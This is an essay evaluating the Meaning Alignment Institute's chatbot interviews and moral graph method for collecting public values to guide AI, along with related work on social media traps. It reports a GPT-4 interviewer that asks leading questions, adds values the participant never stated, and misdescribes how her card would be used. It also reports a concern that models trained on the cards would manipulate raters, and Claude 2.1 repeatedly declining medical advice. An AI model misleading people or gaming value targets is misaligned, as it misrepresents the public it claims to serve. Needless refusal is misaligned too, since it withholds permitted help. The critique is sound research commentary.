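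Edelman says former students have used the method for dating events, a day planner and a network of group houses in San Francisco. He also saw students redesign their products, change policies in schools and research labs, and resolve old arguments. One student and his wife changed cities and jobs. These people had chosen a course about meaning, and most had paid for it, so they were more likely than other designers to welcome such changes. Edelman doesn't compare them with similar people who didn't take the course.

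The School for Social Design describes how a student called Will led a major redesign of the app even.com, which had focused on helping users get a low-cost loan. The new version focused on what users meant by becoming financially empowered, and the school says its methods let the company track this in surveys and dashboards. It doesn't say whether the scores rose or whether users became better off, and some users may have needed only a low-cost loan.

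Edelman told Wright that about 70% of Couchsurfing experiences were positive when he arrived at the company and 94% when he left, and that the company sometimes ran A/B tests of its changes. If the figures are right, that is an impressive improvement, but it came before he developed values cards. It supports asking people about their experiences and testing changes carefully, which a company can do without values cards.

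A fair test of the cards would give two design teams the same brief and the same number of hours with users. One team would make values cards, and the other would hold ordinary user interviews. Someone outside both teams would then randomly assign people to the finished products and later ask how their lives had gone, using questions neither team had written. Questions based on the cards would favour the team that had used them to design its product.

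Even if the cards did well, a team of interviewers can't talk to everyone who uses Facebook. Edelman said in the 2021 draft that he wasn't proposing to collect data for whole societies this way, but he hoped that hundreds of conversations would teach him how to automate the interview.

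## Language models as interviewers about values

Joe Edelman's interview needs a practised team, so it can reach only a small number of people. *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (2023) notes that interviewing in general takes so much time and labour that many interview studies stay small, and the large ones can take years. If three interviewers each spent an hour with each of 500 people, they would work 1,500 hours in total, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

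Edelman also worked with groups. During the pandemic, he had people argue about COVID policies on Zoom, then describe what they found meaningful in living through it, such as keeping their grandparents safe. He told Greenberg that people who had been arguing half an hour earlier began working out how to help each other live as they wanted to. This change may have had little to do with values, since people often get on better once they stop discussing what everyone else should be forced to do. Edelman ran the session with Google Sheets and a complicated homemade setup, which would be hard to repeat with thousands of people.

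### From a database to a chatbot

In 2021 Edelman built a research demo called "Building a Second Heart", which he describes on his home page as a writing interface backed by a database of values. Someone has to find out what people find meaningful before a database can store it.

By 2023 a language model could attempt that part. OpenAI gave a grant to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit that Edelman co-leads, to collect values from the public and use them to guide ChatGPT. The Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-4 written instructions for the interview and connected it to a database of values cards. The Institute described the plan in August and had published results from 500 Americans by late October.

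On 31 December the Institute released a version for personal use, the Values Discovery GPT, to paying ChatGPT users. It asks about the user's own life, whereas the research chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a difficult question. According to the Institute's *Year End Bonus*, a user can begin with someone they admire, a feeling or a decision. Edelman used it to think about his work-life balance. People can keep their cards private or have the chatbot turn them into short "blog posts". One reader reported getting a card called "Home Sanctuary Creation" and said it captured something important to them.

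The Institute lists a second public *GPT*, Let's Go Walking, which makes cards about what people appreciate on a walk. Edelman told Greenberg that he was also working on a mediator, which would find the values behind a disagreement and show them to both sides.

### How the chatbot conducts an interview

In the research version, people choose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent who can't get a 10-year-old off the computer to do his homework, and one about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot then asks what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

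When asked about their values, most people reply with a goal, a rule or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four ways to move from such a reply to what the person attends to.

| Approach | When the chatbot uses it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | What do you pay attention to when you choose by this value? |
| Underlying good | The person gives a slogan or a rule | What good thing is the rule there to make possible? |
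| Personal history | The person can't answer | When did you live this way, and what did you pay attention to then? |
| Role models | The person can't think of a story | Whom do you admire for this, and what would they pay attention to? |

In an invented conversation, Viktor, a retired bus driver, picks the question about homework and writes, "Take the computer away until it's done. Kids need discipline." The chatbot asks what good thing discipline makes possible. Viktor says a boy should learn to finish what he starts, which is still a rule, so the chatbot asks about a time when he helped someone finish something. He remembers the night before a school concert, when his daughter wanted to give up the trumpet. The chatbot asks what he was paying attention to, and he writes, "Which bit she was scared of. It was only two bars. And what she could already play, so I could remind her."

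The chatbot is also instructed to check that a person isn't attending to these things only as a means to something else. It asks Viktor whether the evening would have mattered if the concert had gone badly. He says that it did go badly, and that it was still the best evening they'd had in months.

A separate prompt then turns his answers into a card:

- **Title:** Facing the hard part together
- The particular part of a task that frightens the child
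- Things the child can already do but has forgotten about
- Feelings of pride as the child overcomes the challenge

Viktor never mentioned pride. He tells the chatbot to remove the last line, and it asks whether the new version captures what he cares about.

In the real trial, this part of the process took about eight minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. That completion rate is impressive for a method that Edelman's students struggled to learn, but it doesn't show how many cards were accurate, and a chatbot can reach it by being persistent. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that in such cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. A human interviewer might sometimes conclude instead that there was nothing to write down.

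### Merging similar cards

If 500 people produce 500 slightly different cards, nobody can see which values they share. The software therefore keeps a pool of cards, which starts empty, and compares each new card with those already in it.

First, it converts the list of things a person attends to into an embedding, a set of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It leaves out the title, so two cards don't match just because both say "honesty". The language model then examines the nearest cards and merges two only if they meet all of these conditions:

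- People following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- The person behind one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- Both cards are about equally detailed.
- Both people would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and want to correct it.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of the one drafted from their own interview, and the chatbot asks how well it represents them. Viktor might never see the card about facing the hard part together. He might instead see "Patient guidance", which came from a stranger's story about teaching someone to drive, and decide it was close enough.

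The trial ended with 85 cards, about one for every six participants. It is surprising that so many cards met the conditions, which are very strict if taken literally. People may be more alike than their slogans suggest, or GPT-4 may have applied the conditions loosely. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their merged card, and think they could raise this to 99%.

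The order of the interviews also matters, because the first person to describe a value supplies the wording that the software shows to later participants with similar cards. If a driving instructor is the first to talk about patience, the software may later ask a parent to approve the instructor's version of it. Merging all the cards after the last interview would avoid favoring whoever went first, but participants would then have to come back to approve the result.

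### One participant's interview

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview, with a participant who began by calling abortion murder. They present it as a success because the chatbot moved the participant from an ideological statement to something more personal.

It did get her to say something personal. In her third message she wrote that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and mostly concerned about herself. Later she recalled how scared she had been, and said she now thinks about how other people would feel. Neither a slogan nor a survey question asking whether she was for or against abortion would have captured this.

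But the card left it out as well. Its title was "Religious Adherence", and it told ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. One item was "feelings of loyalty and blessing", although she had mentioned neither. Another was "actions that align with the user's religious beliefs", an idea the chatbot had introduced in its first reply, when it told her that she seemed to believe in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". The chatbot had some basis for this, because she had asked what Jesus would want. But her most revealing answers came after that reply and had little effect on the card.

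Some of the chatbot's questions were also leading. It asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said it did, in nearly the same words. A better question would have been what she looks for when she opens the Bible, or what she would have wanted someone to notice about her when she was scared.

This card is weak by the standards of Edelman's own interview method. It could easily describe someone complying with a norm, and the chatbot never clearly asked whether she would want to live this way if nobody expected it of her.

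She then said that she approved of the card for Christians, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She said no again. It asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

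The chatbot's reassurance misdescribed how the Institute planned to use her card. The Institute was collecting cards to train one model that would work for people across different ideologies and cultures. She gave her final approval after receiving that reassurance.

This is only one interview, and the others may be better. But Klingefjord and colleagues chose it as an example, so they probably weren't looking for the problems it has.

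### When the model suggests the value

Before the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord warned in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by inspiring people with cards that didn't represent their true position, or even give them false values that served whoever was running the system. An undated technical note from the Institute says that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or finding a value that "just sounds good", but the note reports no test of this check. The check also relies on GPT-4 to catch its own suggestions, so if the model rates "loyalty and blessing" as something a Christian would say, it may not flag the phrase.

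The chatbot's instructions steer people toward motives that others can relate to. If someone offers a "bad value" such as white supremacy, the chatbot keeps looking for a motive behind it, like protecting one's community, until the person agrees that this is what they really care about. Edelman told Greenberg that the chatbot, which writes the text of every card, is good at rephrasing contentious statements so that more people can accept them.

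This can be useful. Two people who disagree bitterly about policing may both want their children to get home safely, and they are more likely to discover this if neither begins with a slogan. But "protecting my community" leaves out whom the person wants to protect it from. A white supremacist and a volunteer firefighter could approve the same card and then do very different things. If a chatbot removes the contentious part of what people say, some of the agreement found later will be a result of that removal.

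A company could also abuse the process. Suppose a video site used its own chatbot to ask viewers what they valued, and the chatbot kept steering them towards "staying curious about what comes next". The company could then cite thousands of approved cards as evidence that people find autoplay meaningful. The Institute answers that an outside group can audit how each conversation became a card. This is an advantage over human interviewers, who often leave only their notes. The software could make auditing easier by linking every line on a card to the messages it came from, which would have shown that "loyalty and blessing" came from none of them. Some researchers now add such links when a chatbot infers a person's values.

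### What changes without a human interviewer

The most obvious gain is scale, since hundreds of people can talk to the chatbot on the same afternoon. Klingefjord and colleagues estimate that the interview and later steps use about 35,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per participant. In October 2023 the Institute estimated that it would need $50,000 to pay participants and run the software for a worldwide version with 100 questions instead of three.

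The chatbot also interviews every participant under the same instructions, whereas the quality of a human team's interviews varies. But it can also repeat the same fault in every interview. A model that overuses the word "growth" could distort thousands of cards, compared with the few dozen a human interviewer with the same habit might affect, and those cards would look like evidence that everybody values growth.

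People will also tell a chatbot private things. In 60 of the trial's conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one, according to a language model that searched the transcripts. Some of them might not have told a human interviewer, although nobody interviewed a similar group in person. But a written conversation leaves a complete record, and one of these conversations now appears, without a name, in a published paper. Even people who use the Values Discovery GPT "privately" are typing into an OpenAI product.

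The disadvantages of using a chatbot as the interviewer are harder to measure. In the published interview, the chatbot responded to every answer with a summary and another question. When the participant said how scared she had been, a human interviewer could have stayed silent for a moment, and she might have said more. A good interviewer might also have returned to the pregnancy scare at the end and asked why it wasn't on the card.

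Someone who knew her church might have handled her objection better as well. She believed her religion was true for everyone. The chatbot missed this and treated faith as a personal preference, which ChatGPT could respect in her case and in a Buddhist's. The Institute worried about similar failures across countries, such as a system that works better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians. It also noted that describing one's values takes more introspection than stating a preference, which may favour people who are good at talking about themselves.

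Evidence from other kinds of AI interviews only partly addresses these worries. Economists have built an AI interviewer that can hold thousands of conversations within hours, and had trained sociologists rate its transcripts against what a human expert could have achieved. Such raters can spot leading questions and missed opportunities, but they are comparing a real interview with an imagined one, and they can't tell from a transcript whether Viktor's card describes him accurately. The Institute would learn more by having the same people talk to both the chatbot and one of Edelman's trained teams, in random order and a few weeks apart, and checking whether the cards matched.

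The chatbot in the trial ran on a model from 2023. Today's models would probably follow the interview instructions more closely and ask fewer clumsy questions. But they also write better, so a card that misrepresents someone's values may be more convincing.

### Is a user's approval enough?

The Institute relies heavily on people's approval of the cards. It reports that people felt the finished cards represented what they cared about even better than their own first answers had. This argument has some merit, because most people have had a friend put into words what they were struggling to say, and recognised it immediately. A card could be right in the same way, so it isn't enough to object that the chatbot wrote it.

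But people also recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and horoscopes depend on it. A card about helping a child through something difficult is flattering and would fit many people, and Viktor has just spent eight minutes working towards it. He may also want to be polite, or to finish and get paid.

The Institute could measure how informative participants' approval is by sometimes showing them a card chosen at random from other people's answers to the same question. Suppose that 95% of participants say their own card represents them well. Their approval carries a lot of information if only 30% say the same about the random card, but very little if 90% do.

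A second experiment would test the effect of the leading questions. Among people who choose the homework question, the chatbot could secretly steer a random half towards patience and the other half towards honesty, and the researchers would explain this afterwards. If most people resisted and corrected their cards, the Institute could be more confident that its ordinary interviews find values people already hold instead of introducing new ones. If both halves approved the cards they were given, then asking people for approval would not protect against a biased interviewer.

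The chatbot also asks about past choices, as Edelman's interviewers do, but it relies only on the person's account of what happened. Viktor's daughter, for example, might remember the evening before the concert differently.

How much this matters depends on what the card is for. If Viktor uses the Values Discovery GPT at home and it suggests a value he had never thought of, he can try living by it for a month and drop it if it doesn't suit him, so it makes little difference whose idea it was. But when the Institute uses his card to help decide how ChatGPT should advise other people's children, it is claiming to know what the public values. That claim is true only if the values come from Viktor and the other participants, not from GPT-4.

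## The 2023 moral graph trial with 500 Americans

The chatbot interviews were the first half of an experiment that OpenAI paid for. In May 2023 the company announced ten grants of $100,000 for teams to design ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI didn't promise to follow the results, and wrote that finding better ways to ask the public mattered more than the answers.

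Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Joe Edelman was on one of the ten winning teams. On 28 August 2023, he was still using his school's newsletter to advertise the last places on a course. The next day he announced the Institute for Meaning Alignment, now called the Meaning Alignment Institute.

The Institute first called its project Democratic Fine-Tuning. In the March 2024 paper on the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues called the method Moral Graph Elicitation, which is more accurate because the process collects and combines values but doesn't train a model. Ryan Lowe, the second author, did most of his work on the project while he was a researcher at OpenAI, so OpenAI was closer to the research than is usual for a funder.

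The project grew out of Edelman's complaint about feeds. In its August announcement, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked readers to imagine being Instagram's recommender and wondering whether people regretted what they had paused to watch. A list of user IDs and clicks wouldn't show this, but a language model might be able to work it out. The Institute also worried about models that do whatever their operators want. Armies, banks and political campaigns depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, and the Institute feared that companies would replace them with obedient "artificial sociopaths". It wanted one model that both Republicans and Democrats could consider wise, trained on values the public had helped choose.

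### From a designer's notes to an alignment target

A designer who reads a values card can use common sense to decide when it applies and to find a compromise if two guests at a retreat want different things. An alignment target has to include much more information about when values apply and how to resolve conflicts, because developers must be able to turn it into a training objective.

This is why the chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider rather than what people found meaningful in their own lives. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the best values for an AI may differ from the best values for a person, for example in therapy. This is a bigger problem than it sounds, because a chatbot can copy a person's patience without sharing the reasons for it. An uncle who lets his niece repair her own bike finds it meaningful partly because he loves her and enjoys her company.

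Each card also needed a context, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model wrote the contexts based on the three questions participants could choose from, which were about abortion, homework and the weapons used on January 6th.

Finally, the Institute needed a way to choose between cards. Klingefjord and colleagues thought counting votes would reward whatever was already popular. Few people have advised a frightened teenager about a pregnancy, and those who have may know something the majority hasn't thought of. The researchers wanted people to be able to recognise a better value even if they hadn't come up with it themselves.

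### Deciding which card is wiser

Each entry in a moral graph contains a context, one card, and a second card that people judged wiser in that context. Here, "wiser" means that someone who learns to choose by the second card no longer needs the first, either because the second clarifies what was important about the first or because it balances the first against something else that matters.

In the homework question, participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". The argument was that both aim at a sense of achievement, and that curiosity leads to it more effectively. Participants didn't rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moved from one to the other would be caring about something different, which the Institute calls a shift in focus.

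People find such comparisons difficult in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about characters who had moved from one card to another. It was instructed to work out first what both values were really about, then what the character had come to understand, and finally how each item on the old card had changed. The software picked three stories similar to each participant's own card, and the participant read them and said whether the character in each had become wiser.

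If most people said yes, the software added a link, or "edge", from the first card to the second. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule, under which it also dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were too scattered.

The Institute then ranked the cards with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. PageRank scores each card by the share of time a visitor moving through the graph would spend on it. In the usual version, the visitor follows an edge to a wiser card 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a card at random. If no card is wiser than the current one, the visitor always jumps at random.

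Suppose that there are four cards about homework, and participants have agreed on three edges. Curiosity is wiser than discipline, curiosity is wiser than offering rewards, and facing the hard part together is wiser than curiosity. Discipline and rewards have no edges pointing to them, so they get the same score, $x$. The other two scores follow:

$$\text{curiosity} = x + 0.85(x + x) = 2.7x$$

$$\text{facing it together} = x + 0.85(2.7x) \approx 3.3x$$

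The scores must add up to 1, so $x$ is about 0.125.

| Card (invented graph) | Cards it beats directly | Score | Score without the third edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Facing it together | 1 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The card about facing the hard part together ranks first, although it beats only one other card, because that card beats two others. The Institute justified this method in August with an example of three people. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can also count for Carla's value, since Alice evidently trusts Betty on this subject. This is a fair guess, but Alice might read Carla's card and hate it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume judgements carry over in this way and have evidence for only one step.

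The last column shows that the result can depend on a single comparison, since the winner drops to joint last without the third edge. GPT-4 has a lot of influence over the result because it decides which cards are similar enough to get a story, and participants can only vote on the comparisons they see.

The comparisons also rested on few votes. If 500 people read three stories each, they made at most 1,500 judgements. The final graph had 100 edges, so the average edge had at most 15 votes. If ten out of 15 people say yes, the true figure for the population could plausibly be from about 42% to 85%.

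### What the participants said

The Institute recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented, 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values.

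Klingefjord and colleagues also report a figure of 89%, but they describe what it measures in three different ways. According to the abstract, 89% of participants thought the final moral graph was fair. In the results section, participants saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% of people whose card had lost endorsed the winning card over their own.

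These claims are different, because a participant can accept that her card lost fairly and still think it was better. The description in the results section is the most detailed and probably the closest to the question participants answered. If so, they were judging only a small part of the graph, and 89% approved of that part.

Even on the most favourable reading, the results apply only to the process. The Institute pointed out in October that participants hadn't used a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. People often enjoy a thoughtful conversation about themselves, and participants would have had little reason to complain about a graph that wasn't going to change anything.

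### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

Republicans and Democrats tended to give the chatbot slightly different values. But the Institute found many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different cards and both judged a third card wiser than their own, even though they still disagreed about abortion.

Participants agreed on some ways ChatGPT should help people think. At the time, it often answered contentious questions with a bulleted list of viewpoints. Participants thought it would be wiser to help the user find people with relevant experience or explore the options, and wiser still to help the user examine the different views critically. People in both parties would plausibly want this.

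The result is weaker than it first appears, though. The Institute describes searching for one Republican and one Democrat who chose the same third card, which doesn't require most of either party to agree. Among 500 people, some such pairs would turn up by chance. A better measure would be the share of each party that supported each edge, compared with the share expected from random answers.

The two sides also agreed on something less contentious than the original question. A pro-life voter and a pro-choice voter can both want ChatGPT to help a pregnant girl think clearly, because each expects clear thinking to lead her to the answer they already hold. Their agreement would still be useful to a company building one chatbot for both, but it wouldn't settle how the chatbot should respond if the girl thinks it through and asks where to find an abortion clinic.

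### Women who had considered an abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped to use the graph to find expertise without anyone appointing experts. To test this, they looked at the 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different cards, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the conversations, or about 13 people.

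As the researchers added more participants' judgements, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers had hoped for this result, which suggests that people can recognise a good value that came from an experience they haven't had.

It is also a single card on a single question, yet the abstract states that the process "often" brings expert values to the top. The other 47 or so people with the same experience had given 19 other cards. Treating the most common card as the expert view settles their disagreement by popularity, which the graph was supposed to avoid.

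One of those experts was probably the religious participant whose full interview appears in the paper. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues call the winning card widely endorsed, but don't say whether she endorsed it.

### Six criteria and the competing methods

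Klingefjord and colleagues proposed six criteria for a good alignment target and offered evidence that the moral graph did well on each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It gives clear guidance in particular situations | GPT-4 used the cards to advise a parent whose child refused Ritalin |
| Generalisable | Its values carry over to new situations | Participants were as likely to choose cards written for another question (38.3%) as for their own (38.2%) |
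| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | Informed Autonomy rose as the graph grew |
| Robust | Outsiders can't easily sway it | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else |
| Legitimate | The people it affects endorse it | Participants' answers to the survey |
| Auditable | Anyone can see where a value came from and when a model used it | Each card leads back to particular conversations |

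The evidence for generalisability weakens one of the Institute's reasons for rejecting ordinary voting, its belief that values depend heavily on context. If people choosing considerations for a question about abortion are just as happy with cards from a question about homework, then either context doesn't seem to matter very much or the cards are vague enough to suit almost any question. The software had picked cards close to each participant's own, which may explain some of their satisfaction.

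The robustness test is also mild. It shows that people with strong opinions were content with their cards, but it doesn't show that the process would withstand a political party or company trying to influence the result. Klingefjord and colleagues left organised manipulation for later work.

The researchers argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a small group of paid workers, and that it is hard to tell which of a worker's values lie behind a preference for one answer over another. The objection seems right, but the trial didn't include a group using human feedback, so the comparison with the moral graph rests only on argument.

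Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the other main competitor, an experiment in which the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public how AI should behave. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The results went into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Klingefjord and colleagues complained that many statements were vague, such as "The AI should be fun", and that the principles didn't specify when each applied.

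To compare Moral Graph Elicitation with Polis, the researchers ran two Polis exercises with 300 Americans each. One repeated Anthropic's general question about rules for a chatbot, and the other used the researchers' own question about abortion. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

The team ran the competing method, which many researchers would not have done. But they had also invented the graph, chosen the six criteria and designed the comparison. It isn't surprising that a detailed, contextual data structure did well on criteria that reward detail and context. A different team might have asked whether the method was cheap, gave the same answer twice, or made a chatbot more helpful.

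The survey scores may also reflect the format. One group spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that asked about their experiences, while the other voted on strangers' statements. A third group that had the same conversation but no graph at the end could have tested this. If its members had felt equally well represented, the interview would explain the scores.

The illustration about Ritalin has a similar weakness. One of the researchers played the parent, and GPT-4 gave advice using cards from the graph. For comparison, Claude 2.1 answered using principles from its constitution, and it kept declining to give medical advice. GPT-4's answers are more useful, but both the models and the values were different, so the example can't show which difference mattered.

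Collective Constitutional AI was ahead on one important point because its developers fine-tuned a model on the principles they had collected, which let others examine the model's behavior.

### How much disagreement was left out

Paid volunteers on a website aren't typical Americans, even if their ages and politics match the country's. OpenAI reported that some of its grant teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which went along with more enthusiasm for how AI models behave. This could have raised the Institute's figures for trust. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. The Institute expects the values it collects to be more stable than opinions, and could check this by interviewing the same people again a month later.

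"Wiser" is a loaded word to use with people who disagree. The process also removes conflict at several points before anyone looks for agreement. The chatbot replaces slogans with more relatable motives, and the software merges similar cards and leaves out comparisons on which people are divided. In October the Institute said it had dropped only two of the 71 comparisons with enough votes. People may agree about values far more than expected, or the earlier steps may have already removed most of the disagreement.

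The stories probably added to the agreement. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who said "yes" may have been responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this risk and want more research on how much a convincing story can sway people. The simplest check would be to write every story in both directions. If one group of readers agrees that a father grew wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and another group agrees that he grew wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, then the edge reflects GPT-4's writing.

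The Institute designed the method for problems with an answer that most people could accept, and the August announcement warned against using it where one group must lose. The designers expected such conflicts to show up as cycles, in which people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The trial produced one small cycle, which they ignored when they calculated the results. But a losing group will create a cycle only if its members get to vote on the right comparisons and there are enough of them to form a majority, so a small minority could lose without a cycle appearing.

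One reader of the August announcement doubted that large public processes had ever produced wisdom, and would have preferred to rely on wise elders. The Institute would presumably reply that the graph finds such people by itself. *Position: Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* argues that developers should draw on the study of collective decisions when they combine conflicting views. Klingefjord and colleagues say they want to avoid aggregating people's choices, but PageRank is also a way of adding up votes. It deserves the same scrutiny as any other voting rule, including how easily a coordinated group could exploit it.

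### The model that was meant to follow

Klingefjord and colleagues suggested two ways to train a model on the graph. Developers could find the highest-ranked card for a situation, have people or another model score answers by how well they follow it, and reward high-scoring answers. Or they could write one answer for each card and train a second model to prefer the answers based on wiser cards.

Training a model on the values cards would turn them into targets, and the model might learn to score well on them without following the values they describe. The researchers thought their cards were less vulnerable to this because the cards come closer to what people care about and apply only in certain contexts. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the paper, disagreed. The commenter argued that a model pushed hard to write text that people rate highly on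 particular values would still have an incentive to manipulate them, and thought the early results looked good because GPT-4 was following the cards loosely and filling in the rest with common sense. Nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, so the paper had no evidence against this objection.

In March 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In *Wise AI*, a funding request on the website Manifund, Klingefjord had promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The request raised $5,550, including $5,000 from Lowe and $500 from Ivan Vendrov, another team member. In his final report, Klingefjord wrote only that the rest of the money came from other sources.

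An undated list of projects from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the model as funded and in progress, and the new graph as "synthetic", which suggests that a language model would generate much of the material. That would be cheaper than interviewing thousands of people, and might work well. But the Institute had argued that the public would accept a model's values because people could trace them back to their own contributions, and much less of a synthetic graph would come from those contributions.

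In June 2026 the Meaning Alignment Institute still described the method on its page at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but did not mention a finished model. The Institute may have trained one and kept it private, or abandoned the attempt. No independent group appears to have repeated the trial. A proposal to make a moral graph about housing policy in San Francisco was listed as unfunded. It would have tested the method on a dispute in which some people stood to gain and others to lose.

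OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024 to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. VentureBeat ran an article titled *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* The company continued to collect the public's views, and for a later dataset called CoVal, it had participants rank possible answers from a model and published scoring guides based on what they said. OpenAI offers the guides as a tool for understanding disagreement and warns that different groups of people, or different ways of combining their views, would produce different guides.

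## Proposals to rebuild markets and institutions around meaning

A company that trained a chatbot on a moral graph would still need revenue. If users paid more for flattery than for good advice, it would have a reason to retrain the chatbot. Joe Edelman had come to a similar view about feeds. In his lecture *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, he says he and Tristan Harris once thought social media might improve if companies maximised time well spent instead of time spent. He now calls this naive, because he had assumed the problem was technological.

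Edelman now thinks the trouble lies in how markets, elections and recommender systems measure what people want. Each offers a menu and counts what people pick. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview about his recent work, he argues that choosing one toothpaste or presidential candidate over another may reveal something about price, flavour or party, but very little about how a person wants to live. Menus work well for tastes. Someone can probably get green hiking boots in an unusual size by Friday, but they can't order three friends to hike with every month, because the friends have to want it too.

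Edelman thinks that for generations people have been getting less of the things they want to share. Neighbours used to sit on the porch or in the pub, then families watched television together, then each room got its own set, and now everyone has a phone. He gives no figures for this decline, and other examples could point the other way. But shared things can be hard to buy whether or not people once had more of them.

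### Piling up strangers

Edelman explains the cause with the example of a cook called Margaret. At first she makes dinner for two friends, whom she knows well enough to cook a special dish from their childhood. Nobody else gets to taste her food, however good it is. Then she opens a restaurant. Anyone can come, meals cost less, and competition helps the best cooks become known. But the diners are strangers to one another and she has little time for each of them, so she serves pizza, which nearly everyone likes.

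He uses the phrase "piling up strangers" for arrangements in which one professional deals briefly with each person in a queue of people who have no connection to each other. He sees the same queue behind buttons labelled "purchase", "apply now" and "follow". His reasoning resembles that of the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that some markets have large firms because of the cost of negotiating and forming relationships. Buttons let people join a queue with very little effort, while gathering friends takes as much effort as ever. Funnels and tubes, which serve people's goals, therefore become easier to organise than spaces, where people would want to linger.

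A better metric wouldn't change this. Margaret could ask every diner whether the evening was time well spent, and the answers might help her improve the pizza. But she still wouldn't know about the childhood dish, and a man eating alone might give her five stars while wishing he were at a friend's house.

Edelman admits that the friends-only world was undemocratic, but he gives this too little weight. A restaurant that serves anyone who can pay also serves newcomers and people whose families have fallen out with the neighbours. Many people have moved to cities to live among strangers. Restaurants are also an odd example, since most people go to them with somebody they know.

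### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Economists have found better evidence that a popular product can leave its users worse off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much the account would be worth if other students at the same university left too, and finally how much each student would value having everyone leave, including themselves. The experiments used real money, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

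In the TikTok results summarised by Brookings (2026), students valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, or $39 if fewer people on campus were using it. But the same users would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus. The table treats the ordinary situation, in which everyone uses it, as zero.

| Situation for an average TikTok user | Value over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses TikTok, including her | $0 |
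| She gives it up alone | −$55 |
| Everyone gives it up | +$24 |

She has no TikTok in either of the last two rows, so the $79 difference between them is what other people's use costs her when she isn't on it. The usual measure of consumer welfare counts only the $55, so by that measure TikTok benefits her. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this situation a "product market trap" and find that fear of missing out is a key reason people stay.

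The exact amounts have changed between versions. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports an earlier draft in which students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they were the only ones leaving, but would pay $28 and $10 to have everyone leave. The pattern is the same, though much weaker for Instagram. The averages also obscure differences between students. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, the 2024 version found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platforms, so switching them off would take something away from many of the other students. Few students have lived on a campus without TikTok, so their answers about one are partly guesses.

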